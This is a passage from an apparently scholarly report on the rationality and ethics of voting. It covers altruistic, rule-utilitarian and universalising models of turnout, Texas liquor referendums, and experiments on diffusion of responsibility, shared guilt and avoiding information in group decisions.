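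The philosopher Zach Barnett replies in "Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome" that Brennan's example is misleading. His argument requires that the benefit per citizen be large enough and that the chance of one vote deciding the election be about one divided by the number of citizens. He thinks typical elections often meet both conditions. Most of the difference comes from how sure one is about the 50.5% vote share. If any share between 45% and 55% is equally likely, a vote in Brennan's election has a 1 in 12 million chance of deciding it and is worth about $2,700 to the country.

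Uncertainty about the result does not explain why people vote when everyone knows who will win. The Monkey Cage (2016), a political science blog, put the chance of deciding that year's presidential election at no better than 1 in a million, even in a battleground state. With 320 million people, a $1,000 benefit each and an α of 0.001, a vote at those odds is worth $320 to the altruist. If the odds in a safe state such as California were 1 in 7 billion, it would be worth 5 cents, yet millions of Californians vote. In *Go Vote!*, Brian Weatherson (2008) similarly objected that the model doesn't explain why so many Americans should vote, and he looked for a reason that would apply in all fifty states.

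One reply is that the size of the majority matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* describes the mandate theory, on which a winner with a bigger lead can get more done. If every vote shifts policy a little, the altruist has a reason to vote in California. *Voting as Communicating* points out that the usual pivotal calculation then no longer applies, although that calculation had helped to explain why poorly informed people abstain or leave parts of a ballot blank.

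A lopsided race is a problem for the altruist's turnout and much less of one for her choice, which does not depend on p.

Another objection concerns b. Interfluidity's *Why vote?* reports an argument by two critics, Kindred Winecoff and Phil Arena, that a decisive vote does little net good because the losers' losses roughly cancel the winners' gains. An impartial altruist who believed this would have little reason to vote. The legal scholar Tun-Jen Chiang answers that people's altruism is selective. A voter who cares especially about the poor has a reason to support a transfer from rich to poor even if the gains and losses cancel exactly, and a voter who favors the rich has a reason to oppose it.

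The assumption that concern grows in proportion to numbers looks more doubtful to me than either of these. In a nation of 300 million, it implies that the voter who gives others' gains a weight of 0.001 would value $10 for everyone at $3 million, and that if she alone decided the result, she should hand over everything she owns to secure it. Few people would. If her concern grew only with the square root of N, p would shrink faster than δ grew, and her expected gain from voting would vanish in large elections. She might still switch from B to A as the electorate grew, but at a larger size.

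Finally, voters rarely think in probabilities. In the legal scholar Ilya Somin's account, they multiply the benefit of a victory by their chance of affecting it and conclude that voting is worthwhile but becoming well informed is not. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objects in *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (Cato Unbound, 2013) that voters have never asked themselves whether their vote will be decisive. In *Rational Ignorance Can’t Explain Voter Behavior* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he cites figures that 70% of voters call their individual vote "really important" and 89% say that influencing policy is an important reason for voting.

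The second figure supports the altruistic view, as far as self-reports can. The first is hard to reconcile with explanations of turnout that rely on a careful estimate of p. But an altruist needs p only to decide whether to vote, and can choose between A and B without it. An expressive voter who would back B if her vote were sure to count has to sense, however vaguely, that it probably won't count in order to vote for A instead.

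## Voting by a rule: duty, group welfare and universalising

An altruist decides whether to vote by asking what her own ballot might achieve. She could instead ask what would happen if everybody like her did the same. If every supporter of the shelter stayed home because one vote rarely changes the result, the shelter would lose. Someone who reasons this way has a motive to vote that does not depend on p, the chance that her own vote decides the result.

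### Two kinds of utilitarian

The economist John Harsanyi gave the idea its standard form. His *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of utilitarian, both of whom want to do as much good as possible for everyone taken together. An act utilitarian takes what other people do as given and picks the act that does the most good. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would do the most good if all rule utilitarians followed it.

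In Harsanyi's example, 1,000 voters strongly favour a measure, about 800 people will vote against it, and voting is a small nuisance. An act utilitarian who supports the measure votes only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to turn out, which would make hers the deciding 801st vote. She thinks that very unlikely, so Harsanyi concludes that most of the 1,000 stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians choose between a rule that all supporters vote and a rule that none do. The first does more good, so they all vote and win by 1,000 to 800.

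If all 1,000 supporters vote, the measure gets 199 more votes than it needs. If the rule instead lets each supporter vote with a probability of 85%, about 850 turn out, the measure still passes more than 9,999 times in 10,000, and about 150 people avoid a trip to the polls. Harsanyi's later work allowed rules of this sort, so a duty to follow the best rule doesn't always require a person to vote.

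Harsanyi may have underestimated an act utilitarian's reason to vote. The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* reworks another of his examples, in which a measure passes only if all 1,000 voters turn out for it. Suppose voting lowers each voter's welfare by one unit and passing the measure raises total welfare by 2,000 units. Harsanyi thought an act utilitarian would need to be reasonably sure that the other 999 would vote. But her vote adds 1,999 units if they all vote and loses one unit otherwise, so she should vote whenever she thinks the chance that they all will is above 1 in 2,000.

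Act utilitarians lack a way to coordinate. As a commenter on the post pointed out, they could all vote, all stay at home, or each vote with some fixed probability, and in each case none of them could do better by changing only her own behaviour. With these numbers, that probability is about 99.2%, so nearly everybody goes to the trouble of voting, but the measure passes only about once in 2,000 tries. Rule utilitarians directly choose the pattern in which everybody votes.

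### Two camps and two cut-offs

Harsanyi's example assumes that the 800 opponents vote but gives them no motive. If everybody were a rule utilitarian with the same idea of the public good, they would all favour the same option, and under the best rule only one person would vote. Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni, who later wrote the moral-bias model with Sean Gailmard, therefore started by assuming that voters disagree about the public good.

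*A Theory of Participation in Elections* (Feddersen and Sandroni, 2006) divides the electorate into two camps and assumes that no single vote can change the outcome. Members of a camp agree on which option is better, and they want the election to take as little of people's time and effort as possible. Each member works out the best voting rule for her camp, given how the other camp behaves. Some members are ethical and get a payoff D for following the rule, while the others get no such payoff and abstain.

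The best rule is always to vote only if your voting cost, c, is below some cut-off. Any other rule that produced the same number of votes would have a higher total cost. Feddersen and Sandroni call a pair of rules consistent if each is the best response to the other, so consistency is an equilibrium between camps instead of individuals.

A simple case from Feddersen and Sandroni's 2002 draft of the paper shows how this produces turnout. Let k be the smaller camp's share of the population, and let voting costs be spread evenly from zero to C. The ethical fraction of each camp is unknown in advance and equally likely to take any value from zero to one. Let w be the value of winning, measured as the average voting cost per resident that a camp's members would accept to turn certain defeat into certain victory. D is larger than C, so ethical members always follow their rule.

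Suppose the rules send a share s₁ of the smaller camp's ethical members to the polls and a share s₂ of the larger camp's. The cut-offs are then s₁C and s₂C. On average half of the smaller camp is ethical, so a fraction ks₁/2 of all residents vote for its side, at an average cost of s₁C/2 each. Its voting therefore costs kCs₁²/4 per resident. As long as it expects fewer votes than the larger camp, its chance of winning is half the ratio of the two expected votes, or

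ks₁ / (2(1 − k)s₂)

Each camp raises its cut-off until a further rise would add as much to the cost as it adds to w times the chance of winning. For the smaller camp this gives

w / ((1 − k)s₂) = Cs₁

and for the larger camp

wks₁ / ((1 − k)s₂²) = (1 − k)Cs₂

Solving the two together gives

s₁ = √(w/C) × (k(1 − k))^(−1/4)

s₂ = s₁ × √(k/(1 − k))

Neither formula depends on the size of the electorate, so turnout does not fall to zero in a large one. A rule that keeps everyone at home is never the best one, because some people can vote at almost no cost and sending a few of them to the polls appreciably raises a camp's chance of winning.

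In the table below, C is $40 and w is $5.

| Smaller camp's share | Its cut-off | Larger camp's cut-off | Expected turnout | Larger camp's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20.00 | $20.00 | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | $20.20 | $16.50 | 22% | 59% |
| 20% | $22.36 | $11.18 | 17% | 75% |
| 10% | $25.82 | $8.61 | 13% | 83% |
| 2% | $37.80 | $5.40 | 8% | 93% |

Turnout is highest when the camps are equal in size. A camp with a large advantage can probably win with few votes, so its rule lets more of its members stay at home. The smaller camp turns out at a higher rate but still usually loses. In an even race, an ethical voter whose trip to the polls would cost her $25 stays at home and still gets D, because she is following the rule.

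If Riker and Ordeshook's duty term is constant, everyone whose voting cost is below it votes, in both camps, however close the race and however much is at stake. In the simple case of the ethical-voter model, by contrast, doubling the stakes, w, raises turnout by about 40% until all the ethical members of one camp are voting. Feddersen and Sandroni point out that real turnout is higher in elections people expect to be close, higher in presidential than in state elections, and sensitive to small increases in the cost of voting.

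Not all of these results hold outside the simple case. Feddersen and Sandroni (2005), in *The Calculus of Ethical Voting*, proved under broader assumptions that the minority votes at a higher rate and the majority is still more likely to win, but found an example in which turnout does not rise as the expected margin shrinks. The theory also needs uncertainty about turnout. If both camps knew exactly how many ethical members each had, there might be no consistent pair of rules, because in a tie either camp would want to send a few more voters, and in any other result the winner would want to send fewer.

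### Liquor referendums in Texas

The economists Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin tested a related theory on votes about alcohol. Residents of a Texan county, precinct or town can petition for a referendum on whether to allow its sale, and they held more than 500 of these votes between 1976 and 1996. The questions were similar across places, and the votes were usually separate from other elections, so alcohol was the only reason to go to the polls. Yet turnout ranged from under 10% of the voting-age population to over 75%.

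Coate and Conlin (2002), in *Voter Turnout*, assume that people are group rule-utilitarians, meaning that each person follows the rule that would be best for her own side if everybody on that side followed it. Unlike Feddersen and Sandroni's voters, they ignore the other side's voting costs, and all of them follow the rule. The model has five unknowns: what supporters gain if the measure passes, what opponents lose, the highest voting cost, and two numbers describing the likely share of supporters. Coate and Conlin let the unknowns vary with factors such as the county's religious make-up, the liquor laws of neighbouring communities and the weather on polling day, and estimate the size of each effect from the votes cast.

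Coate and Conlin compared the group model with two simpler ones. In the first, people are more likely to vote the more strongly they feel about the issue, and in the second, they are more likely to vote if they think many of their fellow citizens agree with them. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that either model was as close to the truth as the group model. In the published version, *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* (2004), they reported that the group model fitted the data well and outperformed a simple model of expressive voting.

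The pivotal-voter model, in which each person weighs her own voting cost against her own chance of deciding the result, did worse on the Texas votes. Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008), in *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections*, found that it predicted turnout fairly well but predicted closer results than the referendums produced, and that a simple expressive model did better. The overly close predictions are to be expected, because in such a model people on the bigger side can leave the voting to each other. Feddersen and Sandroni note that even an overwhelming majority may then be no more likely to win than the minority.

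In these referendums, the group rule explained turnout better than a simple expressive model, which explained it better than selfish calculation about p. But none of the models dealt with people voting against their own interests, so the results provide little evidence about whether a low p makes votes more moral.

### Voters who imagine being copied

In Feddersen and Sandroni's theory, a voter needs the payoff D before she will act on the rule. Ingela Alger and Jean-François Laslier instead build the rule into what she wants. Let π(s, t) be her material payoff if she uses strategy s and the other person uses t. Alger and Laslier (2021), in *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, assume that she maximises

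U(s, t) = (1 − κ) × π(s, t) + κ × π(s, s)

The first term is her payoff given what the other person actually does. The second is what she would get if the other person acted as she does. Alger and Laslier take this idea from Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will to be universal laws. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality, and at 0 she is selfish. In a group, she imagines that each of the others copies her with probability κ, so in a very large electorate she imagines a share κ of them copying her.

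Universalising is less demanding for a voter than Harsanyi's theory, since she counts only her own payoff and may imagine only a few people copying her.

Alger and Laslier model turnout in an electorate so large that nobody with κ = 0 would vote. Voters care about the margin of victory and choose how much effort to put into getting to the polls, which determines their probability of voting. In one example, either 80% of the electorate favours party A or 70% favours party B, with equal probability. Before learning which party they will favour, voters decide how much effort they would make in each case. With a κ of only 0.1, A's supporters vote with a probability of 22% and B's with 14%. With a κ of 1, the figures are 61% and 54%.

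If the chance that A has the majority rises to 75% and κ is again 0.1, A's supporters vote with a probability of 28% and B's do not vote. If voters instead decide after learning which party they favour, and imagine that only fellow supporters copy them, both sides always vote with positive probability.

Turnout among universalising voters depends on their caring about the margin of victory. Dierks, Alger and Laslier (2024), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, found that if only winning counts and people imagine only their own side copying them, costly voting disappears on both sides except in knife-edge cases. Unless the race is almost tied, slightly higher turnout among a fraction κ of one side does not change who wins. Feddersen and Sandroni's voters turn out even when only winning counts, because neither camp knows how many ethical members the other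 has.

In a second 2021 paper by Alger and Laslier with the same main title, even a modest κ helps a majority that is split between two similar candidates to unite behind one of them, and it improves how juries use information. A juror who cares only about the result may vote against her own evidence, because her vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and that split is evidence about what they know. A juror who imagines being copied also considers what the verdict would be if the others ignored their evidence too.

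Feddersen and Sandroni applied their approach to the question of who becomes informed. In the model of *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), a significant fraction of the electorate acquires costly information, but some people stay uninformed even when the cost is almost zero. Better information improves the electorate's choice but can reduce the number of people who acquire any.

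### A ballot that costs every voter $100

Suppose identical voters decide on a measure that would cost each of them $100 and help only outsiders, like the foreign-aid tax in Lomasky's example. If everyone copies a voter, she loses $100 by voting yes and nothing by voting no. For any κ above zero she does better to vote no, whatever the others actually do, because a yes vote that others might copy can only make the measure more likely to pass. This rules out an equilibrium in which everybody votes for a measure that nobody wants.

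In a random-dictator vote among 1,000 people, a yes costs an expressive voter 10 cents in expectation, so 50 cents of satisfaction is enough to make her vote yes. By contrast, a voter who imagines being copied counts the chance that the organiser draws her ballot or one that copies it, which is p + κ(1 − p). With κ at 0.1, she reckons that a yes costs her $10.09, and this figure never falls below $10 however many people vote. The same 50 cents of satisfaction would not change her vote.

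This kind of morality therefore works against the low-cost theory, because a fall in p reduces the expected material loss from a moral vote only for a voter who considers the effect of her own ballot alone.

Other rule followers would vote differently, because they count different people's gains and losses. Harsanyi's rule utilitarian includes the outsiders, so she votes yes if they would gain more in total than the voters would lose. She would do the same if she alone decided. Coate and Conlin's voter counts only people on her own side, so she votes no. Feddersen and Sandroni's voter could vote either way, because a camp's preferences may reflect religious or ethical views as well as self-interest.

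Even a voter who universalises only her own payoff might vote yes if she did not know whether she would be a taxpayer or an outsider. If the two were equally likely and each outsider stood to gain $300, everyone voting yes would be worth $100 to her on average.

### Who counts as "everyone like me"?

All of these theories need a group whose members the voter imagines acting alike, and the choice of group affects the answer. Feddersen and Sandroni consider the two extremes. If the group is the voter alone, she abstains. If it is everyone, opponents included, her best rule is for one supporter of her side to vote and everybody else to stay at home. Her opponents would reason the same way about their own side, and the two sides could not both be right. Feddersen and Sandroni settle on the voter's own camp, and they show that this choice loses no generality in their two-option model.

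That argument does not carry over to Alger and Laslier's voters. In their example with a 75% chance of an A majority, B's supporters stay at home if they imagine the whole electorate copying them, but vote if they imagine only fellow supporters doing so. Coate and Conlin defend limiting the group to fellow supporters on psychological grounds, arguing that being on the same side of a contest gives people a shared identity.

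The problem with narrowing the group further is that only Ana is exactly like Ana, and a rule for her alone just tells her to do whatever is best given what others do. The philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons had argued that rule and act utilitarianism are generally equivalent. Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, rejected this and used three voting situations to show that the two can recommend different actions. He requires all rule utilitarians to adopt the same strategy, which prevents a separate rule for each person, but the theorist still has to choose how wide the group should be.

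### Why follow the rule when nobody checks?

If Ana ignores her camp's rule and stays at home, the result will almost certainly be the same and she avoids the trip. Harsanyi answers that a rule utilitarian has committed herself to a strategy and does not reconsider it for each act. Feddersen and Sandroni answer that she gets a payoff, D, from following the rule. They explain what an ethical voter thinks she should do, but they assume that doing it is worth something to her, much as Riker and Ordeshook assumed that voting was.

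Dierks and colleagues find the role of D odd for another reason. D usually exceeds every possible voting cost, so an ethical voter would happily pay any of them. Yet in an even race, the woman with a $25 trip stays at home to save society that expense, even though she alone would pay it and would not mind doing so.

Alger and Laslier's voter needs no such payoff, but she gives weight to something she knows won't happen. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, acknowledge that this has much the same mathematical effect as magical thinking, the false belief that one's own choice influences other people's. They treat it as a preference, which requires no false belief. The support for this preference comes from evolutionary theory. Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that selection favours a κ equal to the chance that carriers of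 a rare new trait meet each other, which can be well above zero when traits spread locally. Applying a κ that evolved in local encounters to a national election requires a further assumption.

### Can data tell a rule from a payoff for voting?

A rule can explain why turnout varies with the closeness and importance of an election, while a constant payoff for voting can't. But a payoff that grows with closeness and importance would predict the same pattern. Each side's efforts to get its members to the polls could also explain it, and Coate and Conlin concede that their Texas data can't distinguish this from people following a rule. A study of US presidential elections by Ron Shachar and Barry Nalebuff (1999) concluded that voters respond to the efforts of party leaders, and that leaders try harder where they expect a close race.

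How people vote is more informative than whether they vote. If an experimenter lowers only p, some expressive voters should switch to the moral option, but a voter who follows a rule has no reason to switch, whether her rule counts everyone's welfare or only her own.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe tried to measure κ directly, in an experiment without voting. Participants could gain G by making another person lose L, much as a seller does by passing off a defective product. Sometimes they knew they were the one deciding. At other times they chose after being told they had an even chance of being either person. Let β measure how much a participant dislikes getting ahead of others. If she knows her role, she takes the money when G ≥ β(G + L). If she doesn't, she takes it when G − κL ≥ β(G + L), so any difference between her choices in the two situations should reveal κ.

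Participants took the money less often when the experimenters drew attention to the chance of being the other person, as the theory predicts if κ is above zero. But the reminder might also have made them more sympathetic to that person, which would show up as a higher β.

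## Shared responsibility and looking away: why group votes may be less moral

The expressive theory works only if a moral vote stays satisfying as its cost shrinks. But that satisfaction may depend on how responsible the voter is for the result. Ana might feel guilty if a shelter fails, or proud if one is built, only to the extent that the result was her doing. In a vote among 10,001 people, she would then have little to feel guilty or proud about. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and some use it to explain why people are less likely to help someone in distress when others who could help are present.

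### How fast does responsibility shrink?

In the 2009 moral-bias model, people still switch to the moral option as p falls if their moral payoff from voting for it shrinks more slowly than p, but not if it shrinks in proportion to p. The payoff, which can include avoided guilt as well as pride, might also shrink faster than p. Suppose the town decides on the shelter by random-dictator vote, so that p is one divided by the number of voters. Ana would be $60 worse off with the shelter, so voting yes costs her $60 × p in expectation. The table gives her three possible moral payoffs: a constant 50 cents, $70 × p, and $70 × p².

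| Number of voters | Expected cost of a yes | Constant payoff | Payoff proportional to p | Payoff proportional to p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 50¢: no | $70: yes | $70: yes |
| 2 | $30 | 50¢: no | $35: yes | $17.50: no |
| 10 | $6 | 50¢: no | $7: yes | 70¢: no |
| 1,000 | 6¢ | 50¢: yes | 7¢: yes | 0.007¢: no |

She votes for the shelter when she decides alone and against it in a group only if her sense of responsibility falls faster than p. Guilt exactly proportional to responsibility would therefore remove moral bias without reversing it.

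### Mice, money and seven other people

The best-known experiment on the subject does find people behaving worse in groups. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered participants in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving nothing and saving a healthy young mouse, or receiving €10 and having it gassed. Participants first watched a video of the killing. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research, had no use for them and would normally have killed them all, as the experimenters explained afterwards.)

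Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who chose the €10 received it, but if any member did so, all eight mice died. Of the group members, 58.6% took the money, and no group saved its mice.

The second result is less striking than it sounds. If group members had behaved exactly like the people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred, so most of the killing came from the rule that all eight had to refuse to prevent it. The evidence for diffusion is the rise of about 13 percentage points in the share of individuals who chose to kill.

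Group members also estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused the money, which was the chance that their own refusal would matter. The lower the estimate, the more likely they were to have taken the €10. People who took it may then have talked themselves into believing their choice made no difference. Falk and colleagues checked this in a second experiment by asking 87 outsiders for the same estimate, and the outsiders' average was close to the participants'. People who care about mice may also expect others to care, in which case the belief and the choice would go together without one causing the other.

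The second experiment replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the participants deciding alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where a single selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, selfish choices rose by 12.5 points in the groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. Group members had learned that they had greatly overestimated the chance that the seven others would all choose the donation, which was about 0.2% based on first-round choices.

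But a ballot works differently from this experiment, in which the €10 was certain whatever the others did, while the good done by refusing it depended on them. Someone who would give up €40 to save eight mice refuses the money only if she thinks her refusal has at least a one in four chance of saving them. She may therefore take it even if her guilt falls no faster than her responsibility. In a referendum, a no vote saves Ana $100 only if it decides the result, so p reduces her expected gain as well as the expected harm. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Moral Transgressions by Groups*, point out the same peculiarity. The experiment is a better model of an official who takes a bribe because a colleague would have taken it anyway, which is one of Falk and colleagues' own examples.

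In each experiment, about 18% of the group members who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing still refused. They may be following a rule or have an expressive payoff worth more than €10.

### Dividing the guilt

Rothenhäusler, Schweizer and Szech (2017), in *Guilt in Voting and Public Good Games*, model something closer to a ballot. If enough people vote for a wrongful measure, it passes and everybody in the group gains x. Only those who voted for it feel guilty, and only if it passes. A supporter whose moral sensitivity is s then bears a cost of

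s × (a + b/Y + g)

Here Y is the number of supporters. Each supporter bears the flat guilt, a, for backing the measure. Supporters divide the shared guilt, b, among themselves. A supporter bears the pivotal guilt, g, only if the measure would have failed without her vote.

If a voter feels only pivotal guilt, voting for the measure brings her both x and guilt of gs with probability p. She supports it whenever x is greater than gs, regardless of the group's size or the number of votes the measure needs, because p cancels. It also cancels for any other moral payoff proportional to p.

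Flat guilt works more like an expressive payoff. A supporter bears it whenever the measure passes, even if it would have passed without her, so she would rather vote no and let others pass it. If the number of votes required is fixed, the share of people willing to support the measure falls towards zero as the group grows. But the number of willing people grows without limit, so the probability that the measure passes approaches one, and the group behaves worse even though each member is less likely to support the measure. This result applies better to a firing squad or a ring of corrupt officials than to an election, because under majority rule the number of votes required grows with the electorate.

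Sharing guilt can make a voter either more or less likely to choose the moral option than she would be if she decided alone. Suppose that Ana would feel guilt worth G dollars if she rejected the shelter on her own, and that in the town's vote the no voters split that guilt equally if they win. The table gives the smallest G that would make her vote yes under ordinary majority rule, using the forecasts from the start of this report.

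| Situation | Expected cost of a yes | Share of the guilt she expects from a no | G needed for a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana decides alone | $60 | all of it | $60 |
| Every other voter is equally likely to vote yes or no | 48¢ | 1 in 10,000 | $4,800 |
| Any yes share from 45% to 55% is equally likely | 6¢ | 1 in 10,500 | $630 |
| Every other voter has a 52% chance of voting no | 0.016¢ | 1 in 5,200 | 80¢ |

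In the even race, p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, while each voter's share of the guilt is inversely proportional to the number of voters. The guilt therefore shrinks faster than p as the electorate grows, and a woman who would have built the shelter herself votes against it. If the shelter is bound to lose, a no vote gains her almost nothing and still brings a small share of the guilt, so she votes yes. On this account, large groups behave worst in close contests.

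Feess and colleagues tested whether people divide guilt when they vote as a group. In their online experiment, with 4,680 participants, groups of three voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for Make-A-Wish, a charity for seriously ill children, and split it. The share voting to take the money was 67% when one vote was enough, 73% when two were needed, and 79% when all three were needed. That pattern fits shared guilt, but when one vote was enough, some people may also have voted no because they hoped somebody else would vote to take the money.

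To remove that temptation, the experimenters asked some participants how they would vote if their own vote settled the matter. The proportions who voted to take the money were 49%, 63% and 78%, so the rule still affected people who knew their vote was decisive. In a further version, random draws replaced the other two members' votes, so participants had nobody to share the guilt with. Under the unanimity rule, 67% then voted to take the money, compared with 78% in an otherwise identical version with real votes. Under majority rule, the proportion fell from 63% to 57%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

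Guilt sharing explained only part of the behavior. Participants still learned how the other two had wanted to vote, and they were more willing to take the money when their partners wanted it, even though the partners' votes no longer counted. Some people who seem to be using a group to avoid responsibility may just be reluctant to disappoint its other members.

### Choices that might never count

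The guilt models leave open whether anything like a constant d exists. An experiment can look for it without a group by varying only the chance that the experimenters carry out a person's choice. In *Social preferences or sacred values*, Chen and Schonger (2022) had people write down anonymously how much of a sum of money to give to an aid organisation and seal the paper in an envelope. A public random draw then determined whether the experimenters opened the envelope and carried out the decision or shredded the envelope unopened.

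Chen and Schonger prove that a donor who cares only about results has no reason to change her gift when it becomes less likely to count, just as an instrumental voter has no reason to change her vote. Nor has a donor who puts duty before everything else. But suppose a donor with $1 cares about the money she keeps and also gets a payoff, b(g), from having decided to give g. Leaving out what happens if the envelope is shredded, she maximises

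p(1 − g) + b(g)

where p is the chance that her decision takes effect. She raises her gift until one more cent adds no more to b(g) than p cents. If each extra cent given adds less satisfaction than the one before, a lower p means a larger gift. This is the low-cost theory's reasoning applied to one person with an envelope.

A gift that changes with p is therefore evidence that the donor cares about both the result and the decision. If the gift rises as p falls, this indicates that she feels a duty to give more than she would for the sake of the result. If the gift stays the same, she may care only about results, only about duty, or about both, with each leading her to give the same amount.

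In the laboratory, with 71 participants, average gifts rose from 25% of the money when the decision had a 15 in 16 chance of being implemented to 38% when the chance was 3 in 16. The sample was small, and the effect was significant only at the 10% level in a simple regression. Online, with about 900 participants, gifts rose from 18% when the decision was sure to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting, but the experimenters could see every decision in the online version.

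Chen and Schonger also considered donors who aim for a certain average donation and give more to make up for a low p. In one version of the experiment the charity got nothing if the envelope was shredded, and in another it got the whole sum. As p fell, such donors should have raised their gifts in the first version and lowered them in the second, but gifts rose in both. A general tendency to misjudge small chances can't explain the result either, because the proof covers the standard theories of that tendency. The proof does not cover Borah's theory, in which only the moral judgement distorts the odds, and that theory could explain the result.

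Because the envelope is shredded unopened, only the donor knows what she decided, but she can still give partly to think well of herself, and shredding does not weaken that motive. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty because economists often model self-image as an investment with later benefits, but their experiment cannot show whether a particular donor gave out of duty or to think well of herself.

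### Not wanting to know

The difference between duty and self-image matters when a voter can avoid finding out what her vote would do. A voter who wants to do the right thing has a reason to find out what it is, while one who mainly wants to avoid feeling selfish may be better off not knowing.

Momsen and Ohndorf (2022), in *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, build a model on this idea. A person who sees herself as green and takes the more polluting option for money feels discomfort (cognitive dissonance), which she can avoid by voting green. In their model, the avoided discomfort corresponds to d and does not shrink with p, so the condition for a green vote is the same as in the 2009 moral-bias model. She can also avoid most of the discomfort by not learning which option is green, although she may then feel somewhat uneasy about deceiving herself.

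They tested the model on 376 people in Innsbruck. In each of 24 rounds, participants chose between two options that differed by 50 cents to €2 in what they paid the participant, and also in the amount of carbon offsets they bought. Carbon offsets fund cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants chose alone, as if shopping. Others voted by majority in groups of 3 or 11, or chose in groups of 3 where a random draw picked one member's choice. Participants saw both options' offsets in half of the sessions, while in the rest they had to click a button to see one option's offset, which was equally likely to be larger or smaller than the other's. Clicking nominally cost one cent, but this never reduced their earnings because of rounding.

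When participants could see the offsets, those voting in groups of 11 made significantly fewer selfish choices than those in groups of 3, as the low-cost theory predicts. The probability p that one participant's choice decided the outcome was exactly one in three in the random draw and at most about one in four with eleven voters.

When participants had to click to see the offsets, the differences between the settings disappeared. Those who avoided the information were mostly in groups of 11 or choosing alone, the settings with the greenest choices when the offsets were visible. So at least some of the extra green votes in the larger groups came from people who were content not to know. A participant who wanted the offsets for the climate's sake could have clicked for free, but clicking in 24 rounds is a mild nuisance, and the information is worth less to a voter who is unlikely to decide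 the outcome.

Two details complicate the support for the low-cost theory. A green majority in a group of 11 bought offsets for all 11 members, so an altruist had more reason to vote green in the larger group, whatever the value of p. People who chose alone, with p equal to 1, made fewer selfish choices than those in groups of 3. Momsen and Ohndorf suspect that group members hesitated to spend other people's money on the climate.

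Other research suggests that people also avoid the choice itself. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review experiments in which some people shared money with a stranger when they had to decide, but kept it when they could skip the decision. Voters can skip a decision by staying at home. If this is common, moral bias is most likely when the moral side is obvious and voters cannot easily avoid the question. It would then be more likely in a ballot on a homeless shelter than in one on procurement rules whose effects take time to look up. However, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2021) found in a field experiment that concern for self-image biased how voters processed information and how they voted, but not what information they collected.

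### How the form of the vote matters

In an open vote Ana can earn her neighbours' approval by voting yes. She gets it whatever the result, so it acts as a larger d and should strengthen moral bias. An open vote also makes blame possible. Feess and colleagues report that Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015), in *Pivotality and responsibility attribution in sequential voting*, found that people who cast the deciding vote for a moral transgression were punished more harshly than others. Blame of this kind grows with p, so it discourages selfish votes most in small committees and works against moral bias. A secret ballot removes the outside audience, so only self-image can produce either effect.

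When people vote one after another, some of them know whether their vote can still change the outcome. Falk and colleagues ran their charity experiment this way with 30 groups. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Among people choosing first, 43% took it, roughly the same as among people deciding alone, but in the second round 77% did. An ordinary roll call should work differently, because once a measure has passed, a member can vote against it and keep a clear conscience without giving anything up. The member whose vote decides the outcome cannot shift responsibility to the others, but in a simultaneous ballot each voter can assume that she is not that member.

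It also matters whether a voter will find out that she decided the outcome, as the person whose ballot is drawn in a random-dictator vote does. Tyran and Wagner ask whether this biases the procedure towards ethical choices. It may well raise the number of moral votes, since a voter may expect to feel guilty if her selfish vote decides the outcome. But she would feel that guilt only if her ballot were drawn, so its expected size falls in proportion to p, the probability that her ballot is drawn, as her expected material gain does. Guilt of this kind therefore can't explain why people would vote more morally as p falls.

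In a secret majority vote, hardly any voter learns that their own ballot decided the result. If the winning side wins by more than one vote, no single ballot was decisive, and if it wins by one, every ballot on that side was. Whether voters learn the count can matter too. Suppose that supporters of a wrongful measure share the guilt equally, and that there will be either one supporter or nine, with equal probability. A supporter who will learn the number expects to bear about 56% of the guilt on average. If she will never learn it and assumes the average number of supporters, five, she puts her share at 20%. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version of this and conclude that people are more willing to support a wrong when they are not told how many others did.

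## When a group votes for what none of its members would choose

Everybody votes yes in Lomasky's foreign-aid referendum because p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, is 1 in 10,000, but Lomasky assumed that figure. In a real vote, p depends on how people vote, which in turn depends on p if the expressive theory is right. To find out whether a group would adopt a measure that every member would reject if deciding alone, one has to solve for p and the votes together.

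### Everyone votes yes and everyone loses $95

An odd number of people, n, decide by simple majority on a measure that will cost each of them $100 if it passes. Nobody can abstain. Anyone who votes yes gets $5 worth of satisfaction from doing so, whatever the result. All the voters are identical and know that they are.

A person deciding alone would lose $95 by saying yes, so she says no. In a group, voting yes is worth $5 to her for certain and has an expected cost of $100 × p, where p is the probability that her vote decides the outcome. She does at least as well by voting yes as by voting no whenever p is 0.05 or less.

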